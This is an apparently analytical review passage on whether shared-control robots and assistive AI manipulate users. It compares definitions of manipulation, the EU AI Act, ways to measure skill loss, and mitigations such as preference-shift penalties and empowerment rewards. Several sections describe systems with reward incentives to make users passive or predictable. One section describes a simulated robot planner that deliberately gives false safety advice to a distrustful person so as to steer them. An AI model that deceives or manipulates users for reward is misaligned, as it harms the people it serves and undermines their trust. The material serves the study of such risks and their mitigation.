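In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people received feedback on how they had been using an assistant and decided for themselves what to do next. Influence in shared control is often less open. A learner may not notice that a car is guiding her along a line chosen to help her learn, and a robot arm that keeps moving towards the other bottle gives no explanation. In both cases the machine's actions influence what the user does. Whether this is also manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several.

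### Influence that people don't notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They consider its threat to autonomy a deeper harm than any money it costs people. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, quotes their explanation that an influence is "hidden" when people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision.

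The best argument for this view is that it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A salesperson who argues for a car and a robber who points a gun both act openly, so their targets can take the influence into account, even if the robber leaves only one acceptable choice. On this view, people who are manipulated don't know about the influence, so they can't weigh or resist it.

But some manipulation seems to be open. Klenk repeats a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which an employee tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that the colleague will lose a promotion. The employee makes no secret of the plan, and it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threats to sulk, neither of which is hidden, among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. Defenders of the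 hidden-influence view reply that the colleague either couldn't resist, which makes the influence coercion, or could have resisted and gave in to a bad reason. That reply preserves the definition by excluding a case that most people would probably call manipulation.

Klenk also objects that the view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. On this view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, even though he would have done the same to a less attentive buyer. Klenk worries that policymakers would then prefer educating the public to restraining manipulators. For driver assistance, that could mean expanding the owner's manual instead of changing the design.

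### Influence that goes around reasoning

On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation. This explains why giving someone good reasons isn't manipulation, and it allows for manipulation that isn't secret. It also fits the common complaint that people keep using habit-forming products without ever having decided to.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe the standard counterexample to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses deliberation. Graphic pictures of smoking damage on cigarette packets arguably work through disgust and fear rather than deliberation, but it isn't obvious that a health ministry manipulates smokers by printing them. Kenton and colleagues add that philosophers haven't settled what counts as bypassing deliberation.

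The account can also miss cases of manipulation. Suppose a politician with no religious faith quotes scripture so that believers will infer that he shares their values. The voters reason well from the evidence he gives them, and his plan depends on that reasoning.

Shared control makes the first problem worse, because people learn most movements without deliberating. The treadmill walkers who learned to press down against a robot's push adapted within tens of steps. If every influence that bypasses reasoning counted as manipulation, almost any device that trains a movement would manipulate its user. The account is more useful for decisions, such as which bottle to take or whether to keep watching the road.

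### Influence that is careless about reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

- they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it

Influence counts as manipulation when the method is chosen without any concern for showing the other person good reasons, even if the manipulator cares whether that person has them. Parents who distract a toddler into putting on a coat know that it is cold outside, but they choose the distraction because it works.

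Klenk's account is strong because it covers both open and hidden tactics and depends on the manipulator's conduct rather than the victim's alertness. It is hardest to defend in ordinary cases, since most advertising would count as manipulative, and so would much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His definition only identifies manipulation, and a further argument has to establish whether a particular case is acceptable. That answer is consistent, but it means that calling a robot manipulative does little to show whether its behavior is wrong.

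To apply the definition to a product, Klenk suggests asking a counterfactual question about its designers. Would they have chosen a meditation app's reminders even if the reminders had shown users no reason to meditate? On his definition, a yes points to manipulation, because the designers wanted the response regardless. (His paper gives the answers the other way round at this point, which looks like a slip.)

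Klenk suspects that most machines can't aim to reveal reasons, because they don't represent reasons at all, so their influence might always be careless. This is less convincing for systems that use language. The robot guide dog that told users to stand closer before reaching for a door handle at least gave them something to reason with. Software that blends joystick commands normally has no way to give users such information, so we have to ask whether its designers were careless.

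### Definitions written for machines

Kenton and colleagues avoid asking what a machine intends. They wrote their definition for programs that communicate in language, but its structure carries over. A program's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the program, for at least one of these reasons:

- it bypassed the person's rational deliberation
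- it left the person with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an inappropriate emotion
- it put the person under pressure, because the program imposes a cost for not complying

They list all three accounts because each alone leaves out familiar tactics. For example, an account based only on faulty mental states misses peer pressure, and one based only on pressure misses trickery.

"Benefit" means a better score on the program's objective, such as a higher reward. A false statement that doesn't improve the score is therefore a mistake rather than manipulation. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, because it includes the smoking pictures and perhaps jokes and stories with a twist. They prefer to detect all such behaviour and judge afterwards whether it is harmful.

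Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't offer a single definition. They describe four features that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** changing people's behaviour or mental states would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its influence will affect some objective.
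- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people would be better off without the influence.

Incentive, intent and harm are all difficult to use as criteria for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it because it had too little training or data. If the definition didn't require intent, a program trying actions at random would count as a manipulator after a single covert, harmful action, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in a machine. Judging harm requires comparing how the person changed with how they would have changed anyway, and people disagree about which changes are bad.

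Carroll and colleagues lean towards requiring that an influence be covert to count as manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. They also reject the cautious policy of treating all deliberate influence as manipulation. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what its students believe, and students can consent to that.

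In *Responsible Personalisation*, a review of robots that adapt to individual users, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) put more weight on whose interests the influence serves. They describe manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives, rather than what the users would want on reflection. They consider influence potentially acceptable when it serves users' own goals, is transparent and lets them refuse.

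Andriella and colleagues separate intended from unintended manipulation. The intended kind starts when designers make engagement or compliance a goal. The unintended kind can develop during use. For example, a therapy robot might learn that a patient responds well to comfortable exercises, offer more of them, and record the patient's continued cooperation as evidence that it chose correctly. Each session's data would then reinforce a choice that holds the patient back, though nobody planned this. The two kinds need different remedies. Reviewing a product's stated goals could catch the intended kind, but the unintended kind may appear only in records of how the robot and its user have changed.

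### What a system can gain from a predictable user

A system trained to improve assisted performance can do so by changing the user as well as by helping, so this training goal may be less harmless than it seems.

Hagenow and colleagues' example of a robot that is good at making coffee shows how assistance can save time by changing what the user asks for. Suppose the user wants tea and coffee equally often, and the arm starts moving before the first joystick input. A drink takes 10 seconds if the arm predicts the choice correctly and 20 if it doesn't, so the average is 15. If the arm makes tea slightly more awkward until the user asks for coffee 90% of the time, the average falls to 11 seconds. If changing the habit adds 100 seconds of slow or contested movements, the time saved makes up for this after 25 drinks. Measured by average time per drink, the system has become more helpful, although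 the user now drinks less tea.

A system trained to do well on one drink at a time gains nothing from changing the user's habits, because the change makes it do worse on the current drink and helps only on later ones, which its training doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about recommendation software, which can't addict anyone with a single video but may do so over many.

The success rate can also rise when users become passive. Suppose the machine heads for the correct object 95% of the time. A user who often intervenes corrects half of its errors but spoils one in ten of its correct movements, so together they succeed 88% of the time. If the user stops intervening, success rises to 95%. Training the machine to maximise success therefore favours behaviour that discourages intervention, even though only the user could correct the errors in the remaining 5% of cases.

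In the error-driven model, a system scored on assisted performance gains nothing from skill loss, because a less skilled user makes the assisted result slightly worse. It may still cause skill loss as a side effect of making the user passive. A system scored on how much difference its help makes, however, gains directly when the user loses skill. At α = 0.8, the gap between a user's errors with and without help is 0.11 when unassisted skill is 0.86, and 0.36 once skill has fallen to 0.55. The help appears about three times as valuable because the user has become worse. Proximal State Nudging measures a similar gap to decide where to reduce help, whereas a product team might use the gap to advertise the system.

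Carroll and colleagues describe how designers can look for such incentives before building a system, by drawing a causal influence diagram of how the system's actions, the user and the reward affect one another. The system has an incentive to control the user's habits if a path runs from its actions through those habits to its reward. This path is easy to find in shared control, because the system's help changes the user's habits, which change the user's later inputs, which affect success.

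Designers can hide the incentive to change users' habits by having the system plan with a deliberately false model in which its actions don't affect the user. Designers of shared control have long done something similar by accident, because they assumed that users give the same input with or without help. A planner built on this assumption can't count a change in habits as a benefit. Dropping the assumption makes the planner's predictions more accurate but also lets it count such a change as a benefit. Even with the assumption, the incentive can return if engineers keep retraining the system on data from real users and select the versions that score best.

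Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, warn that robots could make people more predictable in order to anticipate what they want. They base this on evidence that robots influence behaviour and that behaviour can create new preferences, but they present no new data. The argument is also an inference for shared control, because none of the experiments described so far trained a system on assisted performance over weeks and checked whether it had learned to make its users more predictable or dependent. Where robots did change people's goals, as in the experiment with the mutually adaptive arm, the designers had built them to do so.

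The closest evidence comes from social media. Carroll and colleagues note that companies have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which is consistent with recommendation software having learned that such posts hold people's attention. Network effects and user demand could also explain much of this pattern. Andriella and colleagues add that loss of autonomy may go unnoticed because it looks like success. Nearly every figure a developer is likely to collect improves when a user does less, complies more and finishes sooner.

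### A robot that gives bad advice on purpose

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) uses a simulation to show how a planner can come to mislead someone. In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The robot only advises, so this isn't shared control, but the planning method resembles the one used for the two bottles.

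Guo and colleagues scored each outcome by injury and lost time. With their weights, the costs are:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The robot keeps running totals of good and bad experiences and tracks the person's trust as the good share of the combined total. Correct advice adds 10 to the good total, while wrong advice adds 20 to the bad total because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust.

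The outcome depends on what people do when they distrust the robot and reject its advice. In one version, they ignore the advice and use their own judgement. In the other, which Guo and colleagues call reverse psychology, they do the opposite.

Suppose trust is one third, so the person follows the robot's recommendation one time in three and otherwise does the opposite (reverse psychology). Suppose also that the robot's estimated probability of a threat is 100%. If it recommends gear, the person wears it one time in three, and the expected cost is 94. If it recommends going without, the person wears gear two times in three, and the expected cost falls to 77. The planner therefore recommends going without gear, even though wearing it is the better choice, because the person is then more likely to wear it.

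The bad advice also helps the planner by making the person more predictable in the next round. If the totals are 50 good and 100 bad, misleading the person lowers trust from 0.33 to 0.29, which makes them more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises. Honest advice would raise trust to 0.38, closer to the point where the robot can't predict what the person will do. Misleading the person can help even when trust starts at a neutral 0.5. With 50 good and 50 bad, one piece of wrong advice lowers trust to 0.42, while correct advice raises it only to 0.55. Reliable distrust is as useful to this planner as reliable trust, and quicker to reach.

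Guo and colleagues then added a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its advice proved correct. The bonus starts at about 30 points, falls to 6 by the fifth site and is close to zero at the last. With this bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, including some where trust was slightly below neutral. It still misled a distrustful person at the final site, because the bonus was almost zero and there was no later round in which trust could increase its reward.

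They ran each version of the mission 10,000 times. The table shows average scores for a robot with accurate sensors working with a person who uses reverse psychology. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | Robot's reward | Final trust | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission only | 0.60 | −798 |
| 0.67 | Mission and trust bonus | 0.63 | −801 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | 0.22 | −768 |
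| 0.33 | Mission and trust bonus | 0.35 | −833 |

When trust starts high, the bonus barely worsens the mission score. When trust starts low, honesty makes the score about 8% worse, and trust has barely recovered by the end. A designer who looked only at mission scores would therefore choose the misleading robot.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of reverse psychology. A planner that assumed distrustful people would ignore its advice never misled them, because doing so couldn't steer them. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people used reverse psychology on each other, but they tested no human participants. Misleading people can also make the outcome worse for everyone if the assumption is wrong. With low starting trust, the average score was −809 when the planner assumed reverse psychology but the person ignored the advice, compared with −711 when the planner's assumption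 was correct.

The bonus works partly because trust in this model can rise only when the robot is right. Real people also trust machines for other reasons, such as a friendly manner. If a robot were rewarded for trust itself and could gain it by seeming friendly, it would have a new incentive to manipulate people.

### Four cases

Whether machines like those in the earlier sections count as manipulative depends on the definition used. The first case is a robot arm that keeps pursuing its own goal against the user's input, after its makers have warned users that it may not obey, as in the experiment with the mutually adaptive arm. The second is steering help so smooth that drivers can't tell it from their own input. The third is a training car that secretly guides learners along lines that build their skill. The fourth is an assistance product whose makers tune it to maximise use. The verdicts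 below are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Persistent arm | Undetectable steering help | Secret training | Product tuned for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if the warning is enough | Only if it affects decisions | Yes | Only if users are unaware |
| Bypassing reason | No | Only if it affects decisions | Yes | Depends on how it increases use |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes | No, if it only aims to position the car | Yes, unless chosen to show learners why | Yes |
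| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, through pressure | Yes, if a false belief makes drivers respond in a way that raises its reward | Yes | Yes, unless use rises because the product is useful |
| Carroll and colleagues' four features | Incentive and intent, little covertness | Covertness, other features uncertain | All but harm | Probably all four |
| Andriella and colleagues | Depends on whose goal it serves | No, if it serves the driver | No, if the driver wants to learn | Yes, if use comes before users' interests |

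The accounts disagree about the persistent arm mainly because they disagree about whether openness is enough to rule out manipulation. Users can see the arm moving the other way and can keep pushing, so the conflict is visible and they are free to think about it. For Carroll and colleagues, a user who goes along willingly has been persuaded, and one who gives up has been coerced. Klenk's definition still counts the arm's influence as manipulation, because the planner chooses movements for their effect on the user's goal, whether or not they show why the other bottle is better, and in the experiment there was no such reason.

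Users may also learn too little from the warning. Telling them that a robot has "a mind of its own" doesn't tell them that it is estimating how easily they give in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much people must know before an influence stops being covert. If users must understand the planner's method, the arm's influence was covert despite the warning.

Undetectable steering help is the most covert of the four but the least clearly manipulative, because the motor acts on the car rather than on the driver's mind. The problem begins when drivers mistake the motor's steering for their own and then decide to drive faster or stop paying attention. Klenk's definition counts this as manipulation only if someone aimed for that response. Kenton and colleagues' definition can count it even if nobody intended it, provided the driver's false confidence raises the system's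 reward, for instance by reducing the corrections that work against the motor. This difference over intent matters in practice because a carmaker could truthfully say that it never meant to mislead anyone.

The accounts differ on whether a benefit to the learner excuses secret training. The hidden-influence view and Kenton and colleagues' definition make no exception for influence that does people good. Andriella and colleagues would judge the training more leniently if the learner wants to become a better driver, though it fails their test of transparency. Telling the learner before the first lesson that the car will sometimes guide her towards difficult lines would remove much of the disagreement. If she agrees, she can consent to the training as a whole without noticing each nudge. Klenk's definition might still apply, but he could regard the training as acceptable, like a parent's trick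 with a coat.

Accounts of manipulation come closest to agreeing that a product tuned to increase use is manipulative. But if manipulation requires hidden influence, the product may not count as manipulative when users know what the company is doing. Klenk argues against this with the example of a marketing expert who recognises that advertisers are targeting her with baby products as she approaches 30, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

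How much someone uses an assistive device is also an ambiguous measure. Someone with a spinal cord injury who uses a robot arm all day may be getting what they wanted from it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much they would like to use a product and, after it has changed them, whether they approve of the change. With a robot arm, the answers would distinguish a user who is glad to eat without a carer from one who has stopped trying movements they hoped to keep. The answers aren't decisive, since a person's standards may have changed along with their habits.

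### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- it uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision"
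- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, so in December 2026 it already binds companies that offer such systems in the EU.

The Act combines ideas from several of the accounts. "Subliminal" reflects the hidden-influence view, and the reference to impaired decisions resembles the view that manipulation bypasses deliberation. "Purposefully" brings in intent, although the distortion itself does not have to be intended. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before lawmakers agreed on the final text, proposed identifying purposeful techniques by the system's incentives, its intent and how covert it is. It warned against relying too much on covertness, because guilt trips can be both manipulative and obvious.

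The threshold of significant harm excludes most of the four cases. The persistent arm led people to give up a bottle they had slightly preferred, and secret training leaves learners better off. Steering help that drivers can't detect might count as a subliminal technique, but a regulator would also have to connect it to a distorted decision and to serious harm, such as a crash. The product tuned to increase use is the most likely to fall under the ban, but only if the extra use does significant harm. An introductory passage of the Act says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, which covers many of the robots patients train with.

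Article 5(1)(a) does not fit gradual skill loss well. The ban concerns decisions, and a person can lose a skill without making a bad decision. Someone who switches on a helpful robot arm each morning may be choosing sensibly every time, even if after a year they can no longer steer it without help. It would also be hard to find a manipulative technique, because ordinary blending works as its makers describe and the skill loss is a by-product.

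Slow harm is hard to address under the AI Act. Krook (2025) writes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act covers significant harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent those caused by months or years of conversation with a chatbot. Each exchange can seem insignificant, and telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't stop them from becoming attached to it. Robot arms present the same difficulty, since no single assisted movement does noticeable damage.

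To prove the harm, a regulator would need to know how skilled the user would have been without years of assistance, which even researchers have found hard to establish. The harm may appear only when the assistance fails, and it can then easily look like the user's own mistake.

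## How to measure the change in users and set limits on it

Regulators can't prove gradual skill loss, and designers can't prevent it, without a way to measure it. A user's skill, strategy and reliance on the assistance each need a separate measure, because all three can change while assisted performance holds steady.

### Skill with the assistance off

To find out what assistance does to unassisted skill, researchers can test two groups with the assistance off, before and after a period in which only one group uses it:

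effect on skill = (after − before, assisted group) − (after − before, control group)

Subtracting the control group's change removes whatever affected both groups, such as familiarity with the test.

In a hypothetical example, 40 people use a robot arm for three months, half with assistance set to α = 0.8 and half without assistance. Before and after this period, each person attempts 20 grasps without assistance.

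| Group (invented data) | Successful grasps before | Successful grasps after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8 | 13.8 | 13.2 | −0.6 |
| No assistance | 14.0 | 16.0 | +2.0 |

The assisted group made 0.6 fewer successful grasps than before, while people who kept practising made 2.0 more, so the effect is −0.6 − 2.0, or 2.6 fewer successful grasps. A researcher who tested only the assisted group would find the drop of 0.6 and might ignore it. Most of the harm is failure to learn, which researchers can detect only by comparing assisted users with people who kept practising.

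The Polish colonoscopy study had no such group, so its result is hard to interpret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that a randomised trial found no benefit from the same class of software, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on the software.

A control group helps only if people are assigned to it at random. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the people who chose to ask for AI help scored lower afterwards, but they may have asked because they were struggling. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 354 people to work on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then tried three more problems alone, and those who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily.

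The timing of the test also matters, because only a delayed test can show whether a gap in unaided performance lasts. People are very unlikely to forget fractions after doing a dozen problems with an assistant, so a test straight afterwards may mostly detect difficulty in readjusting to working alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about several experiments, including one in which high-school students did better in mathematics practice with unrestricted AI but then did worse alone than students who had never had it.

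### Changes in how people steer

A strategy shift is a difference between the inputs a person gives with and without help. People never steer in quite the same way twice, so the measure should subtract their ordinary variation:

shift = distance between inputs with and without help − distance between two sets of inputs without help

Each distance is an average over only the positions that the arm reached in both sessions, because assistance takes the arm along different routes and a user who pushes left from a new position may not have changed strategy.

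Aronson and Short used a simpler measure in their bubble game, adding up how far each player's input turned. The arrow keys gave eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and starting or stopping also counted as 45 degrees. A player who pressed left, changed to up-left, then to up, and let go would score 180 degrees.

A low total can mean either that a player aimed calmly at clusters of bubbles or that they held down one key without caring where the ball went, so researchers also need the players' own accounts. Sagheb and colleagues mention other ways to detect a robot's influence, such as removing the robot and seeing whether people behave differently, but warn that not every departure from normal behaviour is meaningful.

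### Accepting wrong help and rejecting right help

Reliance needs two rates, since a user can make two opposite mistakes:

wrong help accepted = times the user gave in ÷ times the user was right and the machine wrong

right help rejected = times the user held out ÷ times the user was wrong and the machine right

To calculate both rates, researchers need to know what the user would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance can't be inferred when the person and the machine already agree, because the result is the same whether or not the person relied on the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) shows that researchers can also use the person's own decision to calculate the best result anyone could get by combining the person's information with the machine's, and then measure how far short of it the pair falls.

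Suppose the 20 invented users at α = 0.8 face two bottles, one too heavy for the arm. Each user says which bottle they think the arm can lift, and the arm then heads for the software's choice. They make 1,000 attempts in the first week and 1,000 in the last. The user's choice differs from the software's in 200 attempts each week. Those attempts divide as follows.

| Outcome (invented data) | First week | Last week |
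|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong, user held out | 60 | 36 |
| Machine wrong, user gave in | 20 | 44 |
| Machine right, user gave in | 78 | 102 |
| Machine right, user held out | 42 | 18 |
| Wrong help accepted | 25% | 55% |
| Right help rejected | 35% | 15% |

The arm reached the right bottle in 138 of the 200 disagreements each week. Someone who measured only success would see no change, although users had become more than twice as likely to accept a wrong choice. They simply gave in more often, in 146 disagreements instead of 98. They hadn't become better at telling good help from bad, which would have led them to accept fewer wrong choices and reject fewer right ones.

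The result also depends on how researchers score it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three scoring systems in current use. The oldest counts a person as over-relying whenever the machine is wrong and the final decision matches it, even if the person had made the same mistake independently. If user and machine both chose the heavy bottle in 50 further attempts each week, over-reliance under that system would rise from 54% to 72%, instead of from 25% to 55%.

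At α = 0.8, a user of shared control may push hard against wrong help and still end up at the wrong bottle, a problem that doesn't arise with advice. Researchers should therefore classify users by their joystick input rather than by the arm's movement. Asking people to name a bottle first may also make them more stubborn than they would be at home.

### Counting the trials until an after-effect fades

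When assistance stops, the error on each unassisted trial can be described by a curve that falls towards a steady level:

error on trial n = settled error + A × r^(n − 1)

Here A is the extra error on the first trial, and r is the share of the extra error that carries over from each trial to the next. If a user's first grasp is 2 centimetres worse than their settled level and 60% of the extra error carries over each time, the extra error falls below 0.2 centimetres on the sixth trial.

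Evaluators also need to compare the settled error with the user's error before they had assistance. If it settles a centimetre higher, the after-effect has gone and something else has changed. The number of trials the error takes to settle can also be misleading, because people relearn while they are being tested. In the error-driven model, a user whose skill has fallen to 0.55 recovers most of it in five rounds of practice, about as fast as the after-effect fades in this example. The direction of the error is a better clue. The treadmill walkers kept pressing down against a push that had stopped, whereas someone who has lost skill would tend to miss in all directions.

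### Separating strength from time

Strong assistance for a month and weak assistance for three months could leave users with the same skill, so a study has to vary strength and time independently. One design would randomly assign people to an assistance strength of α = 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and to either 4 or 12 weeks of use. The table shows the error-driven model's predictions if everyone starts with a skill of 0.86 and each week counts as one round of practice.

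| Assistance strength (α) | Skill after 4 weeks | Skill after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Users are slightly more skilled after four weeks of assistance at a strength of 0.8 than after 12 weeks at 0.6. Comparing only these two groups would make stronger assistance look better for skill.

Half of each group, chosen at random, would take a short unassisted test every two weeks. The other half would take only the first and last tests, because frequent testing might provide enough practice to hide the decline. The researchers would keep the first few trials of each test separate to detect after-effects. A final test, four weeks after people had stopped using the arm and with no practice in between, would show which differences had lasted.

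If assistance erodes skill, users' unassisted skill should fall more with stronger assistance and longer use, and the gaps should remain at the final test. If users are mainly adapting to a new machine, their inputs should change a lot, but their unassisted skill should return within a few trials.

Such a study would have to be large. If changes in skill vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need about 36 people in each group, or nearly 290 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-week difference between α = 0.6 and α = 0.8. To detect the four-week difference, they would need more than 200 in each group. A typical experiment in the field lasts an hour and has ten participants, so it would be very unlikely to detect a difference of this kind.

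Research on AI assistants has a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviewed studies of general-purpose assistants and found none that linked records of a person's use to their later unassisted performance at any meaningful scale. Shared control already has the records, because its software logs every command from the user and the system, but it lacks the unassisted test.

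### A floor under unassisted skill

A designer who can measure skill can also refuse to let it fall too far. In the error-driven model, skill settles where forgetting and learning balance, so keeping it at or above a chosen floor requires:

α ≤ 1 − [floor × (1 − f)] ÷ [g × (1 − floor)]

With f = 0.95, g = 0.3 and a floor of 0.7, the fraction is 0.035 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.39. α can therefore be at most about 0.61. This limit depends heavily on how fast the user learns from errors.

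| Skill floor | Highest α if g = 0.3 | Highest α if g = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | Out of reach |

Even with no assistance (α = 0), a person with g = 0.15 can't maintain a skill of 0.8.

Having users regularly work without help is another way to meet a skill floor. In the model, if a user with g = 0.3 works at α = 0.8 but does every fourth round alone, skill moves between 0.69 and 0.75. The user still gets strong help most of the time, which a permanent cap at 0.61 would not allow. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators run the plant by hand for part of every shift.

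No study described here has tested a skill floor with people. A designer would have to estimate f and g for each user and each skill. Even the form of the equation is a guess when applied to months of use.

### Penalising change in the user

A floor protects skill, but it does nothing about a system that changes what its user wants. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a penalty for that. They studied software that recommends content and earns reward when people engage with it. Such software can raise its reward by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. The penalty compares two valuations of the same choices:

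penalty = value by the user's current preferences − value by a reference user's preferences

They used two references, the user's preferences before any recommendations and the same user's preferences after a period of random recommendations. The second approximates how tastes would change without the system steering them. During training, the system's score gave equal weight to the value of its recommendations under the user's current preferences and under each of the two references.

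| Average score by | Trained for long-term engagement | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained only for engagement left users enjoying content they would have got nothing from at the start. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. However, every user was simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that certain tastes made users more predictable, which rewarded the system for steering them toward those tastes.

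The same idea applies to the arm that makes coffee faster than tea, where each 10-point rise in the share of coffee saved an average of 1 second per drink. A penalty of more than 1 second for every 10 points of change from the user's original habits would outweigh that saving. The penalty could also apply to skill, with the user compared to someone who had practised without help.

### Removing the incentive

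Designers can avoid rewarding a system for what it gains by changing its user, instead of penalizing it for the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and if deliberately interfering with it could do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, and a user's habits could be another.

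They then train the system on an altered score:

score of an action = expected reward if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action

In their example, a robot is running an errand before an ice cream melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long path and 10 for the short one, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot with the altered score evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, so it can respond to changes in the delicate part without having a reason to cause them.

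This kind of score would count future drinks as though the user still wanted tea half the time. Moving slowly to make tea awkward would then only lower the arm's score.

Farquhar and colleagues point out a serious limit to their method. Taking away the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to damage it. In their simulation of content recommendation, the altered score slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

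Unassisted skill is unstable in this sense. In the error-driven model, ordinary blending reduces it even when nothing rewards the reduction. Path-specific training could therefore stop an arm from teaching its user to prefer coffee, but not from weakening the user's aim. A penalty on lost skill would apply whatever caused the loss. Both methods also need a good model of how users would have changed otherwise, and neither paper includes a test on people.

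### Rewarding the user's capacity to act

Another approach rewards the machine for leaving its user with more options. Researchers measure these options by empowerment, which is roughly the number of different outcomes a person's actions could bring about. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. Someone who can get to eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and a locked door that cuts off four of them reduces it to 2 bits.

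Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added this to the reward of an assistant:

reward = reward for the task + c × the person's empowerment

The number c is the weight given to empowerment. The assistant doesn't have to guess the person's goal, since it can help by keeping many goals within reach. In simulations, this method was slower than goal inference when the software had a short, correct list of goals, but far more reliable when the true goal was missing from the list.

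Twenty people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of two software copilots, one of which used empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so that copilot simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely they spread. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with the other, which was trained only on the task. They also tended to feel more in control with the empowerment copilot, although that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because hovering left more future positions within reach than landing did.

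Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that completes code. They trained it to write only the part that another model could predict and to stop where the programmer would have a real choice to make. In a double-blind study, 18 programmers used this assistant and a standard one for 15 minutes each, and 78% expected to enjoy using the new one more. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the standard one. Programmers accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the standard one's.

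Of the four limits, researchers have tested only these with people, and neither study measured how the assistance affected later skill. Ellis and colleagues' participants worked without an assistant only before they tried the two assistants. The design might still help people keep some skills because it leaves decisions to the programmer, and the airline pilots had lost more of their ability to make decisions and keep track of the flight than of their ability to steer.

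But empowerment includes whatever a person can do with the machine. A user who can no longer aim without help can still reach every bottle on the table as long as the arm is working. To protect unassisted skill, the reward would have to measure the user's options with the assistance switched off, which neither study did.

### Limits already in use

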